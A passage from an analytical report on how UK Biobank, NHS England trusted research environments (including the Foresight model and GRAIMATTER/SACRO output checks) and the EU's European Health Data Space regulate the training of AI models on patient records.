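The 700 institutions have not confirmed deletion, but some may have deleted everything and ignored the reminders. The British medical privacy group medConfidential, in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, compares the 700 with the 1,500 and concludes that about half of UK Biobank's customers never confirm deletion. This is only a rough estimate, because the Committee does not say that the 700 are all among the 1,500. If they are, the proportion is probably higher among institutions that should already have deleted their copies, because some of the 1,500 still have projects running.

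A recipient's confirmation that it has destroyed its copy of the data proves little. NHS England, which supplies much of UK Biobank's health data under its own agreement, audited UK Biobank in March 2025. The agreement requires an auditable record of how recipients destroy the data, but the auditors found that UK Biobank did not ask recipients for evidence of how they had destroyed their copies or which storage locations had held them. The auditors still rated the overall risk "Low", the lowest of four grades. The audit took place by video and relied on UK Biobank's paperwork for 25 randomly chosen recipients, so it could not show what remained on recipients' computers.

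UK Biobank could in principle settle the matter by using its right to audit recipients. The Committee's account of how UK Biobank monitors compliance describes annual reports and publication checks but no inspections of recipients. The Committee now recommends that UK Biobank collect the missing confirmations and audit some of them, chosen by risk. This will be slow with about 700 institutions, and an inspector who finds no data on a university's servers still can't rule out a copy on someone's laptop.

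Deleting the data also leaves any model trained on it intact. UK Biobank receives a copy of the weights, but the AI policy does not require researchers to destroy their own copy. If the weights contain recoverable records, a researcher could delete the dataset and still have some of the data.

### The warning about trained weights

The Committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participant-level data to reproduce that data. It called for a faster review of this risk as part of a wider study of re-identification, which means working out who a de-identified record describes.

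The Committee cites no experiment on models trained with UK Biobank data, and it does not distinguish large generative models from small ones that output a single score, though the risk surely differs. Its warning is still a problem for the AI policy, which bars researchers from sharing a model that could possibly reproduce records. If the Committee is right about the risk, many researchers who apply that rule honestly should conclude that they cannot share their models. Those who do share may have tested their models less thoroughly, and UK Biobank cannot tell whether they did because it does not ask to see the tests.

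The planned output check does not obviously solve this. A reviewer can recognise a table of patients, but cannot see records hidden in a file of model weights by looking at it. NHS data platforms have also faced this problem.

### The critics' case and UK Biobank's reply

The listings followed a series of accidental leaks. In March 2026, the *Guardian* reported that researchers had repeatedly uploaded participants' data to GitHub. Scientific journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and researchers sometimes upload the data with it. According to Rocher and Morley, UK Biobank issued at least 80 legal takedown notices, and one exposed file contained hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants.

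medConfidential puts the number of exposures at more than 500 and objects that the Committee's terms of reference excluded them. The Committee did discuss careless uploads as a continuing risk, but it investigated only the Chinese cases in detail. Two of its members interviewed seven executives and two participants, all in one day, and UK Biobank's own general counsel served as its secretary. The report is still candid in places, including the admission that UK Biobank "had not moved quickly enough" in policing researchers. But it is a better source on the three listings than on how often recipients break the agreement.

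UK Biobank's main defence is that all the data was de-identified. In April, its chief executive told participants in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that the listings contained no names, addresses, dates of birth or NHS numbers. He added that there was no evidence that anyone had been identified unwillingly. Rocher and Morley reply that a combination of ordinary facts is often unique to one person. They point out that the *Guardian* correctly identified a participant from two easily known facts.

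UK Biobank answers that this participant had cooperated. That is a fair point about consent, but it does little to show that the method would fail on someone who hadn't. UK Biobank also probably wouldn't find out if somebody identified a participant and kept quiet. The Committee complained of a lack of hard evidence on re-identification and proposed to commission outside research, which would take newer AI models into account.

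The other dispute is over how much UK Biobank should have relied on researchers' honesty. *Trust without safeguards*, published in the *BMJ*, calls UK Biobank an outlier among British data services. It argues that mature services have someone independent check outputs, because researchers are not experts in what might disclose a person's identity. UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes (safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs), a framework widely used by British data services. But it has interpreted "safe outputs" to mean reviewing researchers' publications. medConfidential points out that the official definition requires screening and approval of the outputs themselves.

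UK Biobank replies that suitable software and computing platforms did not exist when it opened to researchers in 2012, and that downloads were then the normal way to share data. It had also begun developing an automated output check before the incident. The reply explains the early years better than the recent ones, since the platform had been open to all researchers for more than four years without an output check. The estimate of 80 staff suggests why UK Biobank waited for automation, as smaller services have far fewer files to review.

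Penalties deter other institutions only if those institutions hear about them. UK Biobank has said that it penalised Yale University over an earlier failure, but medConfidential's *Biobank’s (April) Breach in Context* reports that the group could find no project on UK Biobank's public list that had obviously been closed for breaking the rules. NIH, by contrast, published its cases up to 2018.

### What the closure has cost

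UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers on 23 April to say that the platform had closed. It stopped analyses that were still running and said it expected to reopen in early May. Researchers replied that they would miss deadlines for theses, conference submissions and funded projects. UK Biobank has covered the storage costs, and Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, promised to extend every project by six months, but the extension won't help doctoral students whose funding ends on schedule.

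The disruption goes beyond current projects. UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026) says that it closed all the applications it was reviewing in April and that applicants must start again. *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026), also from UK Biobank, puts the next release in the first half of 2027. Pulse's *No new GP data to be shared by Biobank until security improved* reports that researchers also won't get any new linked health records, including the GP records UK Biobank had sought for years, until the new security measures are in place.

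Some drawbacks for researchers will remain after the closure ends. Researchers who work with medical images objected to the platform in 2024 because it lacked the tools they needed, which led to the exemptions. Output checks will delay every result that leaves the platform, and manual checks will have limited capacity. Universities without much computing power may benefit from a shared platform, but teams with their own specialised software will lose some freedom.

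The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that volunteers may otherwise withdraw. Rocher and Morley fear that the public will stop sharing data if institutions seem careless with it. Few participants have left so far. By 22 May, 276 of the about 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed. Earlier press coverage of Chinese researchers' access had led 166 to withdraw. But these figures cover people who had already chosen to take part, so they are a weak guide to whether others would volunteer for a new study.

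### Reopening

UK Biobank has accepted all nine of the Committee's recommendations. It planned to reopen the platform in phases from September 2026, at first without downloads and then, later in the year, with manual output checks. Collins said in April that automated checks would arrive around the end of 2026. The aim is now early 2027, although the Committee's detailed timetable schedules the last part for between April and June.

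The September date passed with the platform still closed. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* says the platform will reopen only once outside experts confirm that it is secure and the public bodies that supply health records give their approval. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security company had given that confirmation. The approvals were still outstanding three weeks later, when the Chinese news outlet Caixin covered the announcement in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

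The ICO said on 24 April that it was making inquiries (Figueiredo, 2026, *Biobank’s volunteer health data breach prompts UK data protection inquiries*). It does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

When the platform reopens, UK Biobank will admit only researchers and institutions that have completed their training, filed their annual reports and confirmed deletion for every finished project. This rule may well produce more confirmations than years of reminders did, because a university with one overdue project could now lose access for all its others. It also costs UK Biobank much less than sending inspectors. But it gives an institution that has a copy of the data and doesn't plan to return no incentive to delete it, and a university that wants access again quickly may sign the confirmation without searching thoroughly for remaining copies.

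## NHS patient records: from the DeepMind contract to the Foresight model

In October 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS hospital trust in London, sent identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to Google's AI company DeepMind under a contract. A decade later, university researchers trained a generative model called Foresight on the records of about 57 million people. They worked on NHS England's platform, and neither the records nor the model could leave it. In both cases critics objected that developers had used patients' records for purposes outside the original permission. Unlike the Royal Free, which had to trust DeepMind with a copy, NHS England could switch off access.

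### What the Royal Free agreed to

The Royal Free signed its agreement with Google on 29 September 2015. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results and did not use machine learning.

The data went far beyond kidney tests. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024) describes how the hospital's computers generated a message whenever staff admitted or discharged a patient, ordered a test or X-ray, or received a result. Some messages included clinicians' free-text notes. DeepMind received five years of past records, then a live feed until September 2017, when it was due to return the identifiable data and destroy its copies.

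The agreement also did little to confine DeepMind to the app that justified the transfer. It let the companies use the data for more than direct patient care, including to develop and prove capabilities that might help them commercially. In January 2016 DeepMind and the hospital signed a five-year memorandum that envisaged much broader joint research. DeepMind had also obtained ethics approval for a machine-learning project on predicting kidney injury, though the companies gave evidence that they never pursued it.

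The patients did not know that the hospital was sharing their records with DeepMind. English law has a procedure for sharing confidential medical information without consent, under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, but the hospital did not use it.

### A finding against the hospital

On 3 July 2017 the data protection regulator, the ICO, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. The ICO criticised the hospital for not adequately telling patients that it would use their data in the test, according to the announcement reproduced in WiredGov's *Royal Free* (2017). HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) identifies failures under at least four of the Act's principles.

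The ICO ruled against the hospital rather than DeepMind because the 1998 Act placed duties on data controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. The hospital was the controller, and DeepMind was a processor handling the data on its behalf. DeepMind still admitted publicly that it had made mistakes.

The ICO did not fine the Royal Free. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* points out that a fine would have required a failure likely to cause substantial damage or distress. The hospital instead signed an undertaking, a formal promise to change its practices, and Streams could keep using the data.

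The hospital then commissioned a law firm to audit Streams. Doctors may rely on implied consent to share a patient's information for that patient's own care, known as direct care. In May 2018 the auditors concluded that the hospital had not breached its duty of confidence, because testing and operating the app could count as direct care. Neither the National Data Guardian, an official who advises the health system on confidential information, nor the ICO accepted that testing an app was direct care.

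The ICO objected to the use of patient records for clinical safety testing. Google gave evidence that the tests involved 200 to 300 patients, while the ICO's letter referred to about 1.6 million. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide which figure was right. The ICO's objection complicates the use of data licences to require safety tests, because a hospital that asks a developer to test on real patients' records needs a lawful basis for the test itself. The hospital should also release only as many records as the test requires.

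### The failed lawsuit

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He first claimed under data protection law, but dropped that case after the Supreme Court held in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) that each person claiming compensation under the 1998 Act must prove financial loss, injury or distress. He then sued for misuse of private information, a separate wrong in English law.

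A person who sues for a group in this way must have "the same interest" as everyone in it. Both sides accepted that each of the 1.6 million patients therefore needed a realistic claim, so the courts had to consider the weakest claim in the group. They imagined a patient whose record showed only a brief, trivial hospital visit that the patient had already made public. The High Court decided in 2023 that this patient had no realistic prospect of success, and threw out the whole case.

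The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024, concluding that such a group claim "is always going to be very difficult to bring" (Evans, 2024, *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*). A patient with a sensitive diagnosis would have a much better case, but including that patient in the group doesn't strengthen the weakest member's claim. Sharp and colleagues stressed that they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that individual claims might succeed, subject to time limits.

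In practice, few people will pay for a lawsuit over one hospital record. DeepMind therefore faced no fine and paid no damages, although the ICO had found the data sharing unlawful. A developer considering breaking a similar agreement in those years would have seen little in this case to deter it.

### Keeping the records on the holder's platform

A trusted research environment, which the NHS calls a secure data environment, relies less on the recipient's good behaviour. NHS England runs one for national health records, and EU law will require a comparable setting for the reuse of health data. Like UK Biobank, NHS England uses the Five Safes framework, which statisticians at the Office for National Statistics devised in the early 2000s to manage researchers' access to confidential data. Training a model raises a further difficulty for each of the five.

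| Element | What the data holder asks | The difficulty with a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a lawful and worthwhile use of the data? | A general model can predict things outside the approved project |
| Safe people | Are the researchers trained and bound by the rules? | People who never applied for the data may want to use the model |
| Safe data | Have staff removed identifiers and unnecessary detail? | Developers want as many records, in as much detail, as possible |
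| Safe settings | Does the platform prevent copying and unauthorised access? | Training needs powerful chips and sometimes outside software |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something about a person? | Nobody can read a file of weights and tell |

A research team applies for particular datasets for a stated purpose. NHS England can take advice from its independent Advisory Group for Data before it approves a project and signs a data sharing agreement. The researchers then log in to the platform and analyse de-identified records there. NHS England requires them to submit anything they want to download or share, including tables, graphs and code, to the Safe Output service first. UK Biobank's platform lacked this step when participants' records ended up on sale.

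OpenSAFELY, another platform for NHS records, gives researchers even less access. According to NHS England's *Expansion of OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*, the data stays in GPs' computer systems and researchers get results without seeing identifiable records.

Output checkers use statistical disclosure control, a set of rules for spotting results that could identify someone. For example, many services reject table cells that describe fewer than about ten people. Checkers also look for tables that are harmless separately but could identify someone when combined. Suppose one table reports 12 people in a town with a rare disease, and another reports 11 such people under the age of 80. Both numbers pass a minimum of ten, but subtracting one from the other shows that one patient is 80 or older, and a neighbour may know who that is.

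### Why the same check fails on a model

None of Foresight's 243 million weights is a count of patients, so a checker can't apply the minimum of ten to them. Changing or removing a few suspicious-looking weights wouldn't help either, because a memorised record would be spread over many of them.

The project's figures of about 8 billion medical events and 57 million people come to around 140 events per person. The model has only about four weights per person, so it can't have stored everybody's full history. But it could still have stored some histories, and models tend to memorise examples that are repeated or unusual. In health data, the unusual examples may be the records of people with rare diseases, who are also the easiest to identify.

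A generative model makes checking harder because it is designed to produce plausible patient histories. If it outputs a detailed history, the checker has to find out whether that history is made up or copied from a real record. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) argues for auditing models that generate artificial health records the way researchers audit language models. A dishonest researcher could also deliberately write records into the model file to get them past the checker.

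### GRAIMATTER and SACRO

Two publicly funded British projects tried to give checkers a better way to assess a file than reading it. One of them, GRAIMATTER, led from the University of Dundee, published recommendations in 2022 for releasing trained models from trusted research environments. Its team simulated attacks on models to see what an outsider could learn about the training data, and also studied the law and public opinion.

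Some common types of model contain training records by design. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by looking up the most similar past patients, so it has to store past patients' data. A support vector machine keeps some training records to mark the boundary between two groups. Whether other types do depends on their settings. A decision tree sorts patients into ever smaller groups by their characteristics, and if it continues until a group contains one patient, it has recorded that patient's outcome. Requiring a minimum number of patients in each final group prevents this.

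GRAIMATTER therefore recommended dealing with the problem from the start of a project. Researchers should say in their application that they want to take a model out, and choose a type of model and settings that make its release less risky. Its software includes "safe" versions of common training programs, which warn about risky settings and record what the researcher did. Before release, the environment's staff run attacks on the finished model. The project also recommended training for researchers and checkers, and legal agreements covering what happens to a model after release.

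SACRO, which followed in 2023, mostly concerned ordinary statistics. Its software applies the disclosure rules as a researcher produces a table, and flags or removes the risky cells. The researcher can request an exception and give a reason, and a human checker decides. This could save checkers a lot of manual work. SACRO also developed GRAIMATTER's tools for models into a package called SACRO-ML.

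The package's main test is the membership inference attack, which NIH also worries about. The checker tests whether the attack can tell people in the training data from people outside it, so researchers have to keep some patients out of training. An attack that is right half the time is no better than chance. But average accuracy can hide the risk to a small group. For example, a hypothetical attack on a million people might be right 51% of the time overall and yet identify 500 of them with near certainty. Checkers should therefore also measure how many people the attack identifies with very few false alarms.

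A more powerful version of the attack involves training many comparison models, some with a particular person's record and some without, and checking which group the real model resembles. Training 100 comparison models is easy when the model being tested is a small decision tree. Foresight took four days to train on eight graphics chips, so 100 copies would take 400 days on the same equipment. A checker could use smaller copies or more chips, but testing a large model would still require a lot of computing.

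Even then, a failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead, by limiting each person's influence on training and adding random noise. In its basic form, for any set of possible trained models,

P(result with a person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it).

The inequality must also hold with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε protects people better but needs more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. Accuracy tends to fall most for small groups, which matters for Foresight because NHS England promoted it partly as a way to study rare diseases and minorities.

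### Which models can leave

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) runs a trusted research environment that links data from long-running population studies to health and other records. It has avoided the problem through its December 2025 policy, which let researchers apply to bring models in but banned them from taking any out, because the weights might contain participants' data. In May 2026 UK LLC also stopped researchers from bringing in fully or partly trained models, though they can still use AI methods inside the environment.

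The import ban is a serious obstacle for researchers. Developers normally start with a model that has already learned general patterns and adapt it to medical records, which takes far less data and computing power than training one from scratch. UK LLC describes its policy as cautious and expects to broaden the range of imports it allows. Researchers who want to add AI to an approved project currently need a new application and fresh ethics approval.

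Other NHS environments have looser rules on imports. Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, gave a data scientist access to OpenAI's GPT-4 through a private connection from its secure environment. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes how the team used it on de-identified records after the trust's data protection office approved the anonymisation. GPT-4 ran on Microsoft's servers, so this arrangement depends on the contract with the supplier as well as on the environment's security controls.

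UK LLC's ban on exporting models is stricter than NIH's rule, which lets approved users share generative models with each other, and much stricter than UK Biobank's, which leaves researchers to judge whether a model could reproduce records. NHS England kept Foresight inside its environment. Staff can enforce a total ban without understanding the model, but it restricts a simple risk score as much as a generative model of a whole population.

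### How Foresight works and what it could be used for

Foresight treats a medical history like text. Each diagnosis, operation or prescription becomes a token, the unit of a language model's input and output, and the model learns to predict the next one. To estimate someone's risk of a heart attack, researchers can have it generate many continuations of the person's history. If 12 of 100 continuations include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 12%.

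*Foresight* (Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the model, which was trained on hospital records. University College London and King's College London developed the national version. It has the architecture of Llama, Meta's language model, but was trained from scratch on eight national datasets, according to project slides also titled *Foresight* (Ellershaw, 2025). NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* lists hospital admissions, vaccinations and other records from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing resources but had no access to the data or the model.

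The project's documents give different figures for its size. The case study gives 57 million people and over 10 billion events, while the slides give the same number of people but about 8 billion events. The poster *Foresight-SDE* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues) gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The figures may come from different stages of the work or different ways of filtering the records, but it would be good to have one clear account of a project that covers almost everyone in England.

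The most important restriction was on what the data could be used for. The data included GP records that the NHS had collected during the pandemic for Covid-19 research only. The researchers planned to predict both direct and indirect effects of Covid, and the slides mention testing the risk of about 1,500 diseases. Chris Tomlinson, one of the lead researchers, told The Independent that they were also testing whether the model could "generalise to other important healthcare outcomes", such as death within a year.

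It's hard to say what counts as Covid research in a project like this. The pandemic delayed treatment for many conditions, so a study of its indirect effects can reasonably include heart disease or cancer. But if predicting any disease in 2023 counts as Covid research, the restriction excludes almost nothing. UK LLC warned in its December 2025 policy that generative models can predict outcomes far beyond an approved project, and said that its staff regularly audit projects for this.

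### The GPs' complaint and the pause

NHS England and the universities announced the project on 7 May 2025. On 29 May a joint IT committee of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, emailed NHS England. It recommended that NHS England refer itself to the ICO and pause the project in the meantime. NHS England stopped the work in early June. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported at the time that the committee said nobody had told it that GP data collected for Covid research was being used to train an AI model.

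GPs objected strongly because they are legally responsible for their patients' records. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, said they wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

The data, the model and even the unpublished results were on NHS England's own platform, so it could pause the work without having to find copies on a company's servers, like those DeepMind held, or ask a court for an order. The pause came less than a week after the committee's email. Control of the platform did not prevent the disputed training, though, because the researchers had approval and had already trained the model on the full dataset.

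The project remains paused. *The Adolescent Health Study*, by the privacy group medConfidential, reports that the ICO looked into a BMA complaint and found that NHS England was the data controller. It found that Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the research institute whose BHF Data Science Centre had arranged the team's access, was not one. According to medConfidential, the complaint then did not proceed. The ICO does not seem to have published its findings. medConfidential also says that a new government direction in 2026 authorised wider reuse of the Covid GP data. That may remove the legal obstacle for future projects, but it doesn't settle whether Foresight complied with the old rule.

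### Checking medConfidential's criticism

Researchers on the project published a preprint in August 2026, and medConfidential has used it to attack them. One of its accusations is that the Covid restriction was a "fig leaf" which the organisers barely mentioned until people complained. This is overstated, because Digital Health's article about the launch, *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes*, said prominently that the model was limited to Covid-19 research, and The Independent's report said so too. The group's criticism of the publicity's general tone is stronger, because the publicity promised preventive healthcare for the whole population when the permission covered only Covid research.

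medConfidential is on firmer ground about results. According to the passage it quotes from the preprint, the team had trained several versions and run initial evaluations before the pause, but had not yet asked to export even the summary figures. So nobody outside the environment had checked results to look at when NHS England's case study said that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". The case study does add that the model was still in development.

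*Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (medConfidential, 2026) goes too far in saying that the preprint confirms there is no evidence of success. The preprint describes existing evaluations that outsiders can't see. medConfidential also suggests that the team may have shown people unchecked results, because the praise would otherwise have had no basis. Ordinary promotional optimism seems a more likely explanation, and medConfidential offers no direct evidence of a leak.

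Its remaining complaint is about who approved the project. HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England made the decisions, but the preprint credits one of its authors, then a senior figure at HDR UK, with coordinating approvals and access. It also directs people who want the data to an HDR UK email address. This shows HDR UK had a practical role in access, though the email address is weak evidence of who was legally in charge. NHS England's case study says the centre "facilitated" access after rigorous approval.

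medConfidential says Foresight never went to the Advisory Group for Data. When eight of the centre's other projects did go there after the controversy, the group advised NHS England to make sure that each application was open about any models the researchers would create. If that's right, an independent body had no chance to question the most ambitious model before training started. The Five Safes are only as good as the people who answer the questions, and here the dispute was over safe projects, which no amount of technical security can settle.

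### Confidentiality or safety

A trusted research environment would be a good place to enforce a safety duty, because the data holder's staff can read the logs, run the test themselves and refuse to release the model until it passes.

The NHS and UK LLC rules don't use this power to require safety tests, so a model could pass every privacy check and still give dangerously wrong predictions. The Safe Output service checks for disclosure of patients' information, and GRAIMATTER's attacks measure the same risk in models. UK LLC mentions public concern about unfair or biased results, but its policy sets no test for them.

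The Foresight researchers planned to test the model's accuracy by checking whether it gave higher risks to people who later fell ill, and whether its percentages were right, so that about 10 of every 100 people given a 10% risk went on to develop the disease. They also planned to compare its results by age, sex and ethnicity, and against those of a much simpler statistical model. These are sensible tests, but the slides list them as part of the research plan, not as a condition of using the data.

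The NHS gets its safety requirements mainly from medical device law. DeepMind registered Streams with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in August 2016, some months before the Royal Free began using it on patients. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating healthcare AI. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026) reports that the government also introduced monitoring of AI devices throughout their use. The MHRA is starting a third phase of its AI Airlock, a programme for testing AI devices under supervision. Despite its name, the programme does not involve output checks.

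Leaving clinical safety to a specialist regulator is reasonable, since a data office is unlikely to know how to assess an alert for kidney injury. But medical device law applies only to products with a medical purpose, so it may not cover a research model that nobody has yet proposed to use on patients, even one trained on the whole country's records.

Strict confidentiality can also hinder safety testing. Medical models often do worse at a new hospital, where patients and record-keeping differ, so developers need to test them on data from elsewhere. UK LLC acknowledged in its December 2025 policy that researchers want to export models for this purpose, but refused to allow it. medConfidential argues that researchers can do all the necessary safety testing inside the environment and publish only what they learn. This works if the other hospital is willing to send its data into that environment.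 Otherwise, the two data holders need to agree on a secure way to move the model between their environments. Foresight's plan to test the model in other nations would probably depend on such an agreement.

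## The European Health Data Space: conditions written into law

From March 2029, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) will set the terms on which developers can train AI on health records from across the EU. It creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS). One part of the EHDS helps patients and doctors see medical records, including across borders. The other covers secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the original one, such as research, policymaking or training AI.

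Under the Regulation, hospitals, biobanks, drug companies and makers of wellness apps must supply data on request to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state designates. They normally have three months, and the access body can fine them for each day of delay. It also decides who gets the data and on what conditions. A hospital therefore can't withhold its records from developers that refuse to test their models.

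Hospitals can still sign their own contracts. National health bodies are preparing for the EHDS through an EU-funded project, TEHDAS2, and its *D7.1 Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing data-sharing agreements continue alongside the new system. But a developer that dislikes a hospital's contract will be able to apply for a permit to use the same records, which weakens the hospital's bargaining position. The hospital keeps its leverage over developers that want something a permit can't give them, such as a copy of the records on their own machines.

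### From application to permit

A developer applies to an access body, and one application can cover several countries. Under Article 67, the developer must name the people who will use the data and explain what they will do with it and who will benefit. It also describes its safeguards against misuse, the software and computing power it needs, and any datasets of its own that it wants to bring in.

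The purposes permitted by Article 53 include "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including AI systems, as part of scientific research related to health or care. The research must contribute to public health or to the assessment of health technologies, or ensure high standards in care, medicines or medical devices. It must also aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. Under the broad interpretation in the Regulation's preamble, research includes privately funded product development. A company building a diagnostic model should qualify easily, but one that wants clinical notes to improve a general chatbot would have a harder case, though it could argue that many people ask chatbots about their health.

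Article 54 prohibits using the data for advertising or to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance or raising their premiums. It also prohibits using the data to develop products that may harm individuals, public health or society, and gives weapons and tobacco as examples.

The access body then checks that the data is necessary for the purpose and that the applicant has suitable expertise and safeguards. It must also consider risks to national defence and public security. If the application meets the criteria and the applicant has sufficiently reduced those risks, Article 68 obliges the body to grant the permit. If the body refuses, it must justify the refusal and publish its reasons. By contrast, NIH's agreement for the US government's genomic data lets the agency reject a request for any reason.

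If everyone meets the standard deadlines, a developer could wait eight months for the data: three for the decision, three for the hospital to supply the records and two for the access body to prepare them. Extensions to the first two stages can raise this to 14 months, and the body can also set a longer period for preparation. A permit lasts up to ten years, and the body can extend it once by up to ten more.

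Fees must be in proportion to the cost of making the data available. TEHDAS2's *D4.1 Guideline on fees and penalties* (2026) offers an optional formula for sharing the fixed costs of a hospital database among its users. For each type of data,

fee = (patients requested × average cost per patient) ÷ number of projects.

Suppose a hospital spends €300,000 a year preparing the radiology reports of 100,000 patients, or €3 per patient, and ten projects a year use them. A developer that wants the reports of half the patients would pay 50,000 × €3 ÷ 10 = €15,000, plus charges for the application and the computing platform. The fee would be the same even if the reports were worth millions to the developer.

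Under Article 91, companies outside the EU are eligible for data access only if the European Commission has recognised that their country gives EU applicants comparable access, or if the country has joined the EHDS's cross-border network. An American developer might avoid this restriction by applying through a European subsidiary, since the rule depends on where the applicant is established. TEHDAS2 also recommends charging non-EU users significantly more, to favour European ones. This seems hard to reconcile with the Regulation's requirement that fees be non-discriminatory and proportionate to cost.

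### What happens to the trained model

Developers must work in a secure processing environment, the EU's term for a trusted research environment. The access body provides anonymised data if that is enough for the project. Otherwise it provides pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names. Only the access body or a trusted third party can reverse the codes.

The guideline by Schlünder and colleagues is unclear about whether developers can combine these records with data from elsewhere. One sentence prohibits this, and the next allows it if the permit explicitly authorises it. The second sentence fits the Regulation, under which applicants list the datasets they want to bring.

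None of the Regulation's provisions on secondary use deals specifically with trained models, so whether the weights can leave depends on a general rule in Article 73. This rule lets users download only non-personal health data and requires the access body to review each download. Under EU data protection law, information is personal if someone could identify the individual by means that people are reasonably likely to use. A model that reproduces patients' records would count as personal data, while a simple risk score probably would not. The access body would have the same difficulty judging a large generative model as the NHS's output checkers have.

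Schlünder and colleagues interpret the download rule more narrowly, writing that only "anonymised, aggregate outputs" may leave. A file of weights isn't an aggregate in the usual statistical sense, so an access body that follows this wording might keep every model inside. The Regulation allows any non-personal data to leave, with anonymised statistics as one example. The Commission could settle the question in its detailed rules for these environments, which are due by 26 March 2027. *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) contains non-binding proposals meant to inform those rules.

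Until then, countries may well reach different answers. According to TEHDAS2's guidance on anonymisation, member states still need to harmonise their privacy criteria. One country might require a developer's model to stay inside its environment when another would have released it.

The Regulation places few limits on a model once it has left the secure processing environment as non-personal data. Article 68 requires deletion of the data within six months of the permit's expiry but does not mention models, so the developer could presumably sell the model or publish its weights. NIH, by contrast, makes researchers give up their generative models when a project closes.

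This recreates the problem of the insurer that downloads a model trained on a hospital's scans. Article 54 bans using the health data to set premiums, but the insurer would be using the model, might never see a record and would not hold a permit. A court might decide that the ban covers the model because it was trained on the data, but the text does not clearly extend that far.

Developers must also publish their results within 18 months of finishing their work in the environment, and the publication may contain only anonymous data. Article 61 does not define "results or output", so a company could probably comply by reporting how well its model performed, without releasing the weights. Such reports could still help outsiders learn about models that worked badly.

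### Fines, exclusion and revocation

An access body that finds a violation must notify the developer and give it up to four weeks to respond. Article 63 lets the body revoke the permit, stop the processing and exclude the developer from all EHDS data for up to five years. The body notifies the other access bodies, so an excluded developer can't avoid the ban by applying in another country.

The access body can also impose fines under Article 64. For a company, the maximum is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of its worldwide turnover.

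| What the developer did | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Used data outside the terms of its permit | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| Failed to cooperate with the access body | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| Used data for a prohibited purpose | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| Took personal data out of the environment | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| Identified patients, or tried to | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
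| Ignored an enforcement measure | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| Failed to publish its results | None in Article 64 |

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, a 4% fine is €2 billion. By comparison, NIH mostly suspended violators for a few months. The duty to publish is weaker than the others because Article 64 sets no fine for breaching it, but member states must set their own penalties for infringements that the article leaves out. The access body can also exclude a developer that doesn't publish from access to the data.

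A hospital enforcing a contract would have to sue, and would usually recover only the loss it could prove. An access body can impose a fine without proving any loss, although the developer can challenge it in court. Article 74 also makes the developer the data controller for its work in the environment, with a controller's legal responsibilities. In the Royal Free case, the regulator ruled against the hospital because DeepMind was only a processor. The access body will itself be the developer's processor while also enforcing the rules against it.

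Patients have the right to complain to an access body, to ask a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and to claim compensation for harm, including non-financial harm. These rights would have helped Andrew Prismall only partly, because the provision on non-profits covers complaints but not compensation claims.

The fines apply to health data users, the people and organisations with permission to use the data. They would probably not apply to a temporary employee who borrows a colleague's login, which is what the hospital said happened in one of the UK Biobank cases. Data protection law and national penalties might still apply. Article 64 also lets each country decide whether access bodies can fine public authorities, so a public hospital that misuses data might face a large fine in one country and none in another.

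Violators may be easier to identify than in the UK Biobank case, where medConfidential could find no public record of a penalty. Article 57 requires access bodies to publish the measures they take, although Article 63 makes publishing some of the same information optional. Access bodies must also report every two years on their audits and the fines they have imposed.

Fines on this scale could far exceed the losses in the earlier invented example of a developer that skips its safety tests. The environment's logs should also make detection more likely. But fines deter only breaches of the law or the permit, and the Regulation doesn't require developers to test their models.

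### Where safety comes in

The ban on harmful products comes closest to a safety duty. Together with the security check on applications, it should stop a developer from openly using the data to build a biological weapon. It offers much less protection against a model that turns out to be dangerous despite the developer's good intentions, because no provision requires the developer to look for the danger.

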